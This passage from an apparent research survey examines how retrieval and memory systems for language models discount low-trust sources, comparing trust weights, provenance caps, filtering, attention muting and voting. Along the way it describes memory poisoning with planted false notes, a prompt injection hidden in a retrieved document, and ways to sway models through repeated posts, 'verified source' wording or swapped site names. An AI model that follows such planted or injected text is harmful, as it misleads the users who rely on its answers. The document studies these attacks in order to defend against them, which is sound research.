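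When the genuine evidence was labelled untrusted, accuracy fell from 0.8583 to 0.0417. No note containing an answer reached the model for any of the 120 questions. The model declined to answer in 96.2% of cases, which is safer than repeating a planted falsehood but doesn't help a user whose stored notes contain the right answer. An operator who labels a legitimate source untrusted out of caution can therefore make everything from that source impossible to retrieve, and so could an attacker who managed to get true material relabelled.

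The stronger weight kept out harmless untrusted notes more completely than planted false ones. False notes still filled 8.8% of the retrieved context in the original experiment, while harmless untrusted notes filled none of it in the filler test. Unlike the harmless notes, the false notes imitated the wording of the question, which could partly offset the penalty.

### Why Karunanidhi finds no usable weight

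Karunanidhi concludes that no value of the trust weight works in this system. To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose the genuine evidence has a similarity of 0.55, the false note has 0.87, and the fifteenth-best internal note, which is about something else, has 0.35. The 0.32 gap between the false note and the genuine evidence matches the experiment.

If the evidence is untrusted, it gets one of the 15 places only when the head start is below 0.20, but keeping the false note out requires a head start above 0.52. No setting can do both. The same would be true with other similarities, as long as the false note has the same label as the evidence and matches the question more closely. Multiplying by λ doesn't solve this either, because two notes with the same λ stay in order of similarity.

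A designer could accept the weaker goal of letting the false note in but ranking it below trusted evidence, which requires a head start of more than 0.32. With the same setting, untrusted evidence on other questions would stay in the results only if it were more than 0.32 ahead of the fifteenth-best internal note, and in the example it is only 0.20 ahead. Karunanidhi argues that the false notes' advantage is about the same size as the spread of similarities within the memory, which leaves no head start large enough to overcome that advantage but small enough to keep untrusted evidence in the results.

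That part of the case is more an argument than a measurement. The collapse to five correct answers shows that the evidence was never far enough ahead to overcome a head start of 0.544. It doesn't show how often the lead exceeded 0.32, because Karunanidhi tested no weight between 0.15 and 0.35. An intermediate weight might have kept some of the untrusted evidence, but it probably would not have restored accuracy under attack. Even at 0.35, when false notes rarely ranked first, the system answered 45 fewer questions correctly than it did with a clean memory.

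Karunanidhi limits the conclusion to weighted sums and to the range of similarities in this experiment. Honest untrusted evidence would have a bigger lead if the retriever separated relevant from irrelevant notes more sharply, or if the memory were small and held few competing internal notes. All the results come from one memory system with one retriever and one answering model, and the attacker did not adapt to the defence. A more capable attacker would widen the similarity advantage and make the problem worse. Karunanidhi suggests reserving some retrieval places for untrusted notes, but has not built this.

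### Capping trust by channel

A system can also apply the discount when it revises its beliefs, after retrieval has found the statements. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes a memory called Nous that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a software project uses. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, treating each new statement as right with probability

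r = min(provenance, content)

A statement's weight is the smaller of its provenance score, which depends on the channel, and its content score, which depends on how confident the wording is. Hedged wording can therefore lower the weight, but confident wording can't raise it above the provenance score.

Singh added the limit because anyone can write confidently. The part of Nous that scores wording gave confidently phrased false statements an average of 0.96, against 0.25 for hedged ones. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a similar problem in a memory for agents that read health records. The memory scored notes by their content, not their source. When GPT-4o-mini scored the notes, the memory rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 and gave all 82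 a perfect trust score, though 54 of them were planted.

The cap worked well against large numbers of false statements. In Singh's simulation, four trusted reports established a fact, and then up to 50 false reports arrived through a channel with a provenance score of 0.2. The false value never won in any of the 400 trials at each setting. A memory that kept the latest statement adopted the false value after a single false report, and one that counted votes had adopted it by the time there were ten.

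The odds rule explains why volume didn't help. When a fact has two possible values, a report with a reliability of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the value it gives by 0.25, so every extra false report makes the false value less likely. At 0.5, reports have no effect. Above 0.5, each report makes its value more likely, and 50 reports at 0.55 outweigh four at 0.9. Singh's simulations are consistent with this, since the protection held for provenance scores up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

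True reports from a low-trust channel go through the same calculation. At a cap of 0.3, each one multiplies the odds on the truth by 0.43. If the retired surveyor's blog had this cap, every accurate post saying that the footbridge was closed would make the system more confident that it was open. When Singh sent an accurate, correcting source through a channel capped at 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Accuracy was 88% where conflicting reports were sparse and 21% where there was a lot of noise. In a small demonstration with a coding assistant, Nous rejected a legitimate correction and gave the wrong answer, while a memory that retrieved all the statements gave the right one.

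Much of this damage occurs because using a cap of 0.3 on a question with two possible answers means treating the source as wrong 70% of the time. An operator who knows nothing about the source should instead use 0.5, which gives its reports no weight. With three possible answers, the neutral value is one third.

Accurate reliability scores help when sources disagree. In a synthetic test with contradictory reports, Nous was right 100% of the time when Singh supplied reliabilities that matched the sources' true trustworthiness, compared with 74.3% for keeping the latest statement. When every source had the same reliability, Nous scored 67.1%, slightly worse than keeping the latest statement. On a subset of LoCoMo, a benchmark of long everyday conversations, the Bayesian update did not help because people rarely contradicted themselves.

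Singh's security tests were also synthetic, and Singh assigned the trust levels by hand. The protection disappeared when false statements reached the memory through a trusted tool that had picked them up elsewhere. To restore it, the system would have to trace every statement to its original source. Singh describes this kind of tracing but did not build it.

### Losses in ordinary use

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four memory defences on ordinary LoCoMo conversations, which contain no attacks. One defence, a provenance check that blocks anything not from the user, blocked none of 2,250 messages. However, LoCoMo doesn't record where messages came from, and the check treated them all as the user's own, so the result doesn't show whether the check would reduce accuracy in real use.

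One of the other defences removed retrieved notes that a language model judged untrustworthy. The model judged each note without seeing the question or the conversation the note came from. This defence withheld at least one note for 14.9% of the questions, but accuracy changed by only +0.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.6 to +3.8). A review of 50 withheld notes found good reason to distrust only two. Another 26 were harmless and relevant to the question, but removing them turned a right answer into a wrong one in only three cases.

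This filter judged notes one at a time and dropped about 2% of them, so the model usually still had most of the notes the search had found. A source-based penalty applies to every note from a channel at once. In Karunanidhi's test with untrusted evidence, all the notes that contained the answer had the same label, so when the penalty removed one, it also removed the others that could have replaced it.

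## Filtering, muting and voting over retrieved documents

After retrieving documents, a system can delete the doubtful ones, reduce their influence on the model, or choose the answer by a vote across documents. Researchers have measured how all three methods affect accuracy, and in some tests the loss is under one percentage point. But most of those tests contain no true statements from weak sources, so they can't measure the main drawback of discounting by source.

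### Deleting a document or muting it

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, compared deleting doubtful documents with making a language model pay less attention to them. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads, of which Llama3-8B has 1,024, set how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. The weights in each head add up to 1. CrAM changes them in three steps:

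1. It rescales each document's credibility score s to (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).
2. In selected heads, it multiplies the attention weight of every token by the rescaled score of the document that the token belongs to. The tokens of the question keep their full weight.
3. It scales the weights up so that they add up to 1 again.

The rescaling always gives the lowest-scoring document zero and the highest-scoring document 1. If five documents score 10, 10, 10, 10 and 9, the selected heads therefore give the last one no weight, just as they would if it had originally scored 1. The method is soft only because the model can still read the muted document through the other heads, which are unchanged.

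To choose the heads, Deng and colleagues muted a false document in one head at a time and measured how far the probability of the false answer fell. They then used the heads with the largest average effect over 100 questions. Muting false documents in every head instead lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 64.4% to 51.5%. Muting a document in every head should be about the same as deleting it, but the model scored 64.3% when the false document was absent. So most of the 13-point loss probably comes from disturbing the model's attention rather than from losing information.

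For each question in the main comparison, the model received four Wikipedia passages and one short news-style document that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written to support a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored the credibility of all five. The table gives the percentage of Llama3-8B's answers that exactly matched a reference answer.

| Documents and defence | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 55.7 | 20.6 |
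| Four Wikipedia passages | 64.3 | 33.1 |
| Four passages and one false document, no defence | 36.8 | 16.0 |
| Same five, scores shown to the model | 49.5 | 24.2 |
| Same five, low scorers deleted | 57.7 | 26.6 |
| Same five, low scorers muted (CrAM) | 62.2 | 30.7 |

With deletion, accuracy on TriviaQA is 6.6 points lower than with the four Wikipedia passages alone, both because some good passages are deleted and because some false documents remain. The longer preprint, *CrAM* (2024), reports that the scores separate the two kinds of document with an AUC of 0.801, which means that a randomly chosen Wikipedia passage outscores a randomly chosen false document about 80% of the time, if ties count as half. Any threshold will therefore make both kinds of error.

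The 6.6-point gap could come entirely from false documents the filter missed or, if it caught them all, entirely from useful passages it removed. An unfiltered false document lowers accuracy by 27.5 points, so missing it on 24% of the questions would produce the whole gap. The published results don't separate the two errors.

These questions also make deleting documents seem less harmful than it can be, because the model already knows many of the answers. A filter that deleted all five documents would have scored 55.7% on TriviaQA, only two points below the actual filter. The model has no such knowledge to use when the question is about a local footbridge.

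CrAM beat deletion by 4.5 points on TriviaQA and 4.1 on Natural Questions, which favors soft weights, but part of that lead may come from how Deng and colleagues made the false documents. Many of these named the right answer in order to deny it, for example by stating that Einstein, not Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. The model can still pick up the name "Röntgen" from such a document when it is muted rather than deleted. When the researchers replaced the right answers in the false documents with "xxx", CrAM's accuracy with perfect credibility scores fell by 0.7 points on TriviaQA and 3.1 on Natural Questions. They didn't repeat the comparison with deletion. If the named answers raise accuracy by as much when a model assigns the scores, they account for most of CrAM's lead on Natural Questions but little of it on TriviaQA.

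The model-generated scores also had nothing to do with sources, because the prompt asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge each text from its own knowledge. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* objects that this defeats the purpose of retrieval, which is to supply facts the model doesn't know. For example, a model scoring texts this way can't check whether a flood closed a bridge last month. The experiment is therefore evidence about how to apply a credibility score, but not about whether a source's standing is a good basis for one.

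### A rerun in 2026

*ReliableRAG*, published in August 2026, compared deletion with CrAM again, and this time deletion did better. It used three models and three sets of questions that require facts from several documents. When a model assigned the scores, deletion beat CrAM in seven of the nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. Its average lead was 4.3 points.

The version with deletion in this test also showed the model the scores of the remaining documents, so its result can't be credited to deletion alone. Showing the scores without deleting anything never fell more than 0.2 points behind, so the threshold had almost no effect on accuracy. The rerun mainly showed that these models did better when they could see the scores than when CrAM altered their attention. Deng and colleagues had found the reverse, so the two studies together don't settle whether a designer should delete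 documents or mute them.

The new method in *ReliableRAG* scores individual statements instead of documents. One language model breaks each document into short statements made up of a subject, a relation and an object, and another rates how credible each statement is. The system then calculates

reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

and links the best statements into chains of reasoning. An α of 0.4 gave the best balance on the tuning questions. With a higher α, more false statements got through. With a lower one, the system could exclude useful statements, even though the scores in this test were perfect, because a credible statement may have little to do with the question.

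Scoring individual statements can preserve a true sentence from an otherwise false document. On HotPotQA, one of the three question sets, Llama3-8B with model-generated scores answered 40.3% of the questions correctly from the selected statements. When the system used the same selection to pick whole documents, accuracy was 32.3%, probably because this also brought back the documents' false statements. With perfect scores, whole documents did slightly better than statements (55.1% against 53.4%), since nearly everything selected would then come from Wikipedia and the extra context could help. The main comparison always includes a false document when it tests this method, so it doesn't report the method's accuracy without one.

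All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. A more capable model might make better use of visible scores, or do better without them, so the sizes of these gaps may differ in newer models. But the two ways a filter loses accuracy don't depend on the model.

### Voting on the answer

A vote limits the damage any one document can do, without needing credibility scores. RobustRAG, an earlier defence that Shen and colleagues used for comparison, has the model answer the question from each document separately. It then collects keywords from those answers, keeps those that enough documents support, and writes the final answer from them. It doesn't use the documents' sources or ranks.

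Shen and colleagues' own method, ReliabilityRAG, votes in a different way:

1. The model answers from each of the ten top documents separately. The system drops any document for which the reply is "I don't know".
2. A second model, trained to recognize contradictions, compares every pair of answers.
3. The system finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If several groups are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked documents.
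4. The model reads the documents in that group in full and writes the final answer.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. The attack was a prompt injection in which one of the ten documents contained instructions to give the attacker's answer. The Natural Questions columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the last column gives an AI judge's score out of 100 for short biographies.

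| Method | Natural Questions, no attack | Top document attacked | Tenth document attacked | Biographies, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 |

Without an attack, RobustRAG loses 6.2 points on Natural Questions and almost 20 on biographies, although it gives every source the same weight. Part of the known loss in robust systems therefore comes from voting rather than from discounting weak sources. Shen and colleagues attribute the loss to the keywords, which can't capture all the information in a long answer. For example, if only one page mentions a person's first job, that detail gets one vote.

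ReliabilityRAG also follows the majority, but it uses the vote only to choose documents, which the model then reads in full. It loses 0.6 points of accuracy on Natural Questions, or three answers out of 500. The accuracy lost to source weights in a voting system should be measured against the same vote with equal weights, because a comparison with an undefended system would also include losses caused by the vote.

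The small loss is weak evidence that discounting low-standing sources reduces accuracy only slightly, because this version uses rank only to break ties. The rank also measured relevance rather than standing. Shen and colleagues took their documents from Google Search, but Google's snippets were often cut short, so they reordered the documents with a model that scores relevance to the question. The "less reliable" documents were therefore the less relevant ones, which a system can usually ignore without losing much accuracy.

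The vote itself can suppress a lone true report, whatever its rank, when other pages contradict it. Suppose the search for the footbridge returns three old tourist pages that list it as open and the surveyor's post that reports it closed. The tourist pages form the largest consistent group, so the system drops the post, even if it ranks first. If the tourist pages didn't mention whether the bridge was open, the model would answer "I don't know" from each of them, and the post would win the vote.

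Shen and colleagues prove that if the contradiction detector is perfect and attackers control fewer than half of the documents, the vote keeps exactly the honest ones. The proof assumes that honest documents never contradict each other. Outdated pages break this assumption. The tourist pages and the surveyor's post are all honest but contradict each other, so the procedure treats the post as it would treat an attack.

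### The chance that a low-ranked page is read

Finding the largest consistent group takes too long when there are many documents, so Shen and colleagues use random sampling for searches that return 50. In each of 20 rounds, the system draws two documents and the model answers from that pair. The system then holds the vote among the 20 answers. Sampling makes rank a weight, because each document's chance of being drawn is 0.9 times that of the document ranked above it.

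The 50 weights, starting from 1 and falling by a tenth each time, add up to about 9.95. The document at rank i therefore has a probability of 0.9^(i − 1) / 9.95 in each draw. There are 40 draws in all, and the system can draw the same document more than once, so

chance of being read at least once = 1 − (1 − probability per draw)^40

| Rank | Probability per draw | Chance of being read at least once | Share of questions on which a planted document survived the vote |
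|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 99% | 61.4% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 80% | – |
| 25 | 0.8% | 28% | 12.3% |
| 50 | 0.06% | 2% | 0.8% |

The last column comes from Shen and colleagues' tests with Mistral-7B on news questions. A true document at rank 50 would probably do no better than a planted one if it contradicted the others, because the procedure doesn't distinguish between them. Although the weighting is formally soft, in practice it removes the last document from 98% of searches.

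Sampling accounts for some of this exclusion, since even with equal weights each of the 50 documents would have only a 55% chance of being read. Under the 0.9 rule, the system would need about 600 rounds instead of 20 to give the last document a 50% chance, and each round requires another answer from the model. A designer could also make the weights fall more slowly. A factor of 0.97 would raise the last document's chance to 29%, but an attacker who controlled that document would benefit too.

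None of this lowered accuracy in the published tests. With 50 documents and no attack, GPT-4o-mini scored 68.6% on Natural Questions with sampling and 65.4% without a defence. It had scored 66.6% when it read only the top ten, so the other 40 documents distracted it more than they helped. The questions were mostly about well-known facts, and the relevance model had already moved the most useful documents to the top.

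The result might not hold for obscure subjects. Shen and colleagues suggest that when a search engine supplies its own reliability scores, the weights may drop more sharply for niche questions than for encyclopedic ones. Niche questions are also the most likely to depend on a low-ranked source, so the steeper discount could do the most harm there.

### Asking the most reliable sources first

RA-RAG, the system in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, is the only one of these systems that weights sources by an estimate of how often they are right. It makes the estimate before it answers any users, with a set of 200 test questions and a loop:

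1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each test question, have the model answer from each source's documents separately, and take a weighted vote.
3. Score each source by how often its answers matched the winning answer, leaving out questions on which it had nothing relevant.
4. Turn each score into a new weight, and repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing.

The new weight, a simpler alternative to the log-odds weight, is N × score − 1, where N is the number of sources and the score is how often a source agrees with the winning answer. With nine sources, one that agrees 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, one that agrees 60% of the time gets 4.4, and one that agrees 10% of the time gets −0.1.

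A model's own knowledge can distort the estimate of a source's reliability. The model should reply "I don't know" when a source has nothing relevant, but in one test Llama3-8B gave the right answer from memory 26% of the time. The loop would then credit the source for the model's knowledge. RA-RAG therefore checks whether the document supports each answer, which reduced such cases to 4%. The check also rejected a few good answers, so the share of correct answers from accurate documents fell from 96.4% to 94.3%.

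In a test with one good source and four mostly false sources that rarely had anything relevant, the check raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.7%. A system that knew each source's true reliability scored 54.1%.

Once RA-RAG has the weights, it goes through the sources from most to least reliable, skips any that have nothing relevant, and stops when it has four answers. An experiment with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions compared this method with two alternatives.

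| Number of sources | All sources vote | Four most reliable with something relevant | Four most reliable, relevant or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.597 | 0.597 | 0.588 |
| 10 | 0.744 | 0.727 | 0.663 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.768 | 0.689 |

With 1,000 sources, relying on four of them lowers accuracy by 9.1 points if the system always uses the same four, but by only 1.2 points if it can keep going down the list. Most of the loss from a short list of trusted sources therefore comes from the subjects those sources don't cover. Continuing down the list also takes little work, since RA-RAG consulted fewer than nine sources per question on average.

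A fixed list would probably do much worse outside this experiment. Each simulated source had documents on about 60% of the questions, so the top four would all lack an answer only 2.6% of the time. If each covered 5% of the questions, which is still generous for a specialist website, all four would lack an answer 81% of the time. A system that moves on to the next source could still reach the surveyor's blog, as long as the more reliable sources have nothing about the bridge.

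The weights themselves reduce accuracy only slightly when most sources are good, and they improve it substantially when most are bad. In a test on Natural Questions with Llama3-8B and nine sources, eight sources were right 90% of the time and one was right 10% of the time. RA-RAG scored 73.7%, and an equal vote scored 74.0%. When seven of the nine sources were mostly false, RA-RAG scored 55.8% and the equal vote 32.7%. However, learning which sources are reliable requires them to have enough questions in common, and many marginal sources cover too little for that.

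### The statements missing from the tests

Deng and colleagues' test with perfect scores has the same flaw as the test in *ReliableRAG*, because a language model wrote every low-rated document to be false and every high-rated one came from Wikipedia. So the only true statements a filter could wrongly delete are details in documents whose main claim is false.

RA-RAG's benchmark is a partial exception. Its simulated sources vary in accuracy, averaging 60%, and a source that is right 30% of the time still answers some questions correctly. But the results are averages over all questions, so they don't show what happens when a weak source is right and stronger sources are wrong. With nine sources that each cover 60% of the questions, only about five of the 1,400 test questions would be covered by a single source, and a system could fail on all five without visibly changing its score.

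The label "high credibility" can also be wrong, since passages from a trusted source don't always help. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) treated Wikipedia passages as clean and passages a model had written to be false as poisoned. GPT-4o answered 74 of 100 questions about common misconceptions correctly without any documents. With three clean passages, it got 28 of those 74 wrong, even though the search for the passages had included the correct answer. Replacing one of the three with a false passage raised the number of errors only to 31. Yigit-Sert suggests that the Wikipedia passages may have been noisy or incomplete.

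A better test would separate the rating of the source from the truth of the statement, which gives four cases:

| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| **High-rated source** | Discounting removes competitors of the right answer | Discounting removes documents that could correct the error |
| **Low-rated source** | Discounting removes the right answer | Discounting removes the wrong answer |

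The usual tests cover only cases in which discounting helps. They leave out cases where a low-ranked source is right, so that discounting it directly lowers accuracy. Karunanidhi's test with untrusted evidence covered such cases for one agent memory. The usual tests also leave out cases where an established source is wrong and discounting other sources makes the system more confident in the mistake.

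A researcher could test all four combinations of passage accuracy and source rating by taking one true and one false passage for each question and presenting each under both a high-rated and a low-rated source. The wording has to stay the same when the source changes. In the existing tests, the false documents are AI-written news stories and the true ones are encyclopedia text, so a scorer could do well by recognizing the style.

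The questions should concern facts that can't be in the model's training data, such as recent local events or invented ones. Some should have only one relevant document, because discounting reduces accuracy most when nothing else gives the answer, and others should have documents that contradict each other. The researcher would then run both kinds of question with the discount on and off and report the four results separately.

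An operator could average the four results, weighting each by how common that case is in real searches. Suppose a filter raises accuracy by 30 points when a low-rated source is wrong, lowers it by 50 points when such a source is right, and changes nothing for high-rated sources. A test in which low-rated sources are always wrong would show only the 30-point gain. In real use, the filter would raise accuracy only if more than 62.5% of the relevant statements from low-rated sources were false. To estimate that share, the operator would have to check a sample of the low-rated documents retrieved for its own users' questions.

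## Which sources language models prefer on their own

A system with no filter, trust weight or vote can still discount a source, because the language model that writes the answer often sees the site's or author's name beside each document. Experiments published in 2026 found that models favor some names over others without being told to. "Prefer" and "trust" here describe a measurable tendency in a model's answers, not an opinion.

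### Government, newspapers, then individuals

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) isolates the effect of a source's name by using facts that models can't already know, about invented people, buildings, events and organisations. The researchers changed one detail at a time, such as a birth date or the location of a headquarters, to an equally plausible alternative, producing 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. They attributed the two versions in each pair to invented sources of different types: government agencies, newspapers, named people and social media users. Thirteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download) then read both versions and chose between them.

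The measure compares the model's choice with and without the source names:

preference = P(A, with sources shown) − P(A, with no sources shown)

If a model gives version A a probability of 50% when neither version has a source, and 62% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes any tendency to choose A for other reasons. Schuster and colleagues also showed each pair in both orders, because models often favor an option for its position.

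All 13 models preferred a version with a named source to one marked "No source available". When both versions had sources, 11 of the 13 ranked government and newspapers above named people and social media users. The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. Every model also tended to favor newspapers with higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

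A retired surveyor with a little-read blog would probably rank low, but the experiment doesn't show that the ranking is wrong, because it used invented facts and neither version of an invented fact is true. A civil registry probably does know a birth date better than an anonymous account. Schuster and colleagues say that no source ranking is right in every context, and that people from marginalised groups can be more credible than the institutions that drown them out. The preference does harm when the individual is better placed to know, for example when a walker is standing at a closed bridge.

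An operator can't reliably find these preferences by asking the model. When the researchers asked models which of two sources was more credible, the stated preference significantly matched the model's behaviour in 139 of 195 comparisons and significantly contradicted it in 38. The preferences remained when the models were given a third option, "Can't be answered". Most models seldom chose it, although nothing in the prompt could settle which version was true.

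### Repetition can outweigh standing

Repetition can make a model prefer a weak source to a stronger one. In another experiment, one version of a fact came from a government agency and the other from social media. Schuster and colleagues varied how many accounts supported the social media version and how many times its text appeared.

| Social media version | Average change in preference, in points |
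|---|---|
| Two accounts, text shown once | 6.17 |
| Two accounts, text shown twice | 33.90 |
| One account, text shown twice | 30.04 |

Whenever the social media text appeared twice, all 13 models favored it over the government's version. Pasting in the first account's text again had a large effect and adding a second account's name had little, although a second independent witness should add weight and a repeated statement should add none. An attacker could therefore gain almost as much from duplicating a post as from recruiting a second account to post it, and an honest second witness adds little unless the text appears again.

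Prompting the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better on Gemma-3-4B, the only model the researchers tried it on. They trained a copy of the model to give the same answer probabilities when a statement appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. The training also penalized changes to the model's answers when nothing was repeated.

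The training examples used only newspapers and named people, but the benefit carried over to government agencies and social media. When government and social media sources conflicted, the training and a prompt to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points. When a government statement conflicted with an unattributed one, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points, and the preference for government fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points.

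After the training, two accounts with separate copies of a statement also had an effect closer to that of two accounts sharing one copy. This protects against copied posts, but probably also reduces the influence of two people who reported the same thing independently.

### Choosing between real websites

The preferences also appear when models search the live web. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers. Each model searched, read up to ten results at a time and selected the ones that suited the request. Another model, which couldn't see the site names, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results from different sites that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list.

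All 12 models favored some sites and avoided others in all three areas. Among the most common sites, the median preferred site had a selection rate about 15 points above that of an average site, and the median avoided site was about 18 points below it. The type of site alone doesn't explain these preferences. All 12 models favored Walmart, but only two favored Target. Ten favored the hotel site Booking.com, while half avoided its competitor Expedia.

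The preference could outweigh the user's own requirements. Song and colleagues compared pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other, counting only cases where the agent selected exactly one of them. When both items came from sites the model neither favored nor avoided, it chose the worse item 19% of the time. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, that rose to 68%. With the sites reversed, it was 2%. (All three figures are medians across models and areas.)

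When one of the two sites was neutral, most models rejected a better item from an avoided site more often than they chose a worse item from a preferred site. This is direct evidence that a model can reject the better option because of its source, although the options were products, hotels and papers rather than statements of fact.

Items from different sites can differ in ways that a list of requirements misses, so the researchers also hid the site names and web addresses and then restored them. Restoring them raised the average score by 5.8 points for preferred sites and lowered it by 5.9 for avoided sites. In most models, the web address alone produced over 80% of the change.

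They then swapped the labels on pairs of items without changing the titles or descriptions. The same item did better under a preferred site's name in every model and every area, though a few differences were too small to be statistically significant. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the advantage was 27.0 points for products, 20.1 for hotels and 14.1 for papers. Anyone who can change the displayed name can exploit this effect. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which studied eight news outlets and models that read images as well as text, warns that people could use source names to launder or suppress content.

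### How a model learns to use the name

A site's name can be useful evidence when the page leaves something out. When a product description gave no price, some agents' stated reason for choosing a preferred shop was that it usually had low prices. Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both products, and all five models tested then chose the preferred shop less often, by between 2.8 and 28.3 percentage points. Most of the preference remained in several models, however. Qwen3.5-27B chose the preferred shop 96.4% of the time without the added prices and 93.6% of the time with them.

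Training can create this habit even if nobody intends to reward a particular site. The researchers trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labeled with the name of an invented shop. One shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs. After training, the models chose that shop 70–75% of the time when the two products were equally good. When each shop had the better product in half the training pairs, the models developed no preference. Balanced training also reduced an existing preference for Amazon, from 54–63% of choices to about 50%.

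A similar process could teach a model to distrust blogs. If blogs are wrong more often than government pages in the training examples, the model may learn to rely on the source label even when the text contains better evidence. Balancing the examples would weaken this shortcut, but it would also remove a real difference in reliability that helps when the text contains no other clue. The shopping experiment used equally good products, so it couldn't measure that loss.

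### Deference to a claim of authority

Models can also give a source too much weight because the prompt describes it as authoritative. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the questions with the note "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. For every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note changed 45–88% of the answers that had been correct without it.

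In the five open-weight models, the phrase "verified source" changed the most answers and hedged wording changed the fewest. For most of the eight models, the source note did more damage than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. Training a model not to flatter its user may therefore leave it just as likely to follow a false document.

Kumar and Chopra found evidence of this separation inside the models. They calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between prompts with and without a source note, then removed that component while the model was answering. In Qwen3.5-27B, this reduced agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 points but agreement with wrong users by only 16.8. Removing the corresponding component for users reduced agreement with wrong sources by 10.8 points and with wrong users by 41.6.

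A related intervention made four of the five open-weight models less likely to follow wrong sources, with no detectable loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Those tests don't require the models to rely on a source, so they don't measure whether the models also became less likely to follow correct sources.

A model that is 80% sure of its answer to a question with two possible answers should switch if a source that is right 95% of the time contradicts it. But the model in this experiment had no evidence that anyone had verified anything. Anyone who writes a web page can put the word "verified" on it, so the word is a much weaker signal than a record of where the page came from.

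Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models multiple-choice questions in five languages and tested endorsements of both correct and wrong options. When a note said "a subject expert" had chosen a wrong option, the models switched to that option on 41.1% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. When the note said most people had chosen it, they switched on only 12.5%.

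Accuracy was 49.9% with an irrelevant note, 30.0% with an incorrect note from an expert, and 84.9% with a correct one. At these rates, deferring to the expert raises overall accuracy if such notes are right more than about 36% of the time. A test in which the experts are always wrong would show only the harm from this deference.

The models differed greatly in how they used a source's stated track record. The table shows how often each model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when the note gave the source's accuracy.

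| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma and Claude followed the source more when the prompt called it highly reliable. Qwen followed it about equally in all three conditions. GPT-5.4 also barely responded to the stated reliability, but it seldom switched in any condition.

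### Belief in sources that deserve no weight

In other tests, models trusted sources they should have ignored. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of particular sites, from Encyclopaedia Britannica to a fan fiction archive. In one task, the only document that answered the question was fictional or had no named source. The instructions told the model to ignore untrustworthy documents and to say "I don't know" if it had nothing better. Every model still repeated the untrustworthy answer more than 35% of the time, and most repeated it nearly 100% of the time.

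The same models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. They could evidently tell the two apart, but often failed to reject a bad source when it was the only one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and those that reasoned step by step before answering did better, so current models may accept unreliable sources less often.

As with the attack success rate, a model could get a perfect score by never answering. Rewarding refusals is reasonable when the document is fan fiction, but if it were the surveyor's blog post about the footbridge, the same scoring would count a correct answer as a failure.

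Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how baseless hints affect the answers of three small models. They asked the models multiple-choice questions and added that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a particular option was correct. On average, the friend's and the dog's hints had almost the same effect, and the professor's had a larger one.

On average, each type of hint added a roughly fixed amount to the log-odds of the suggested answer when the model's initial probability for that answer was between 10% and 90%. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability from 20% to 40%, or from 50% to 73%. The log-odds rule also adds a fixed weight for each source, so the models erred in the size of the weight.

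If a source answering a four-option question is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 3r/(1 − r). This factor is 1 when the source is right 25% of the time, which is chance, so the hint should have no effect, and it is 0 when the source is never right, so the hint should rule the answer out. Yet even when told that the source was right 25% or 0% of the time, the two models tested became substantially more likely to choose its answer. Warnings not to trust a quoted passage reduced its influence but didn't eliminate it.

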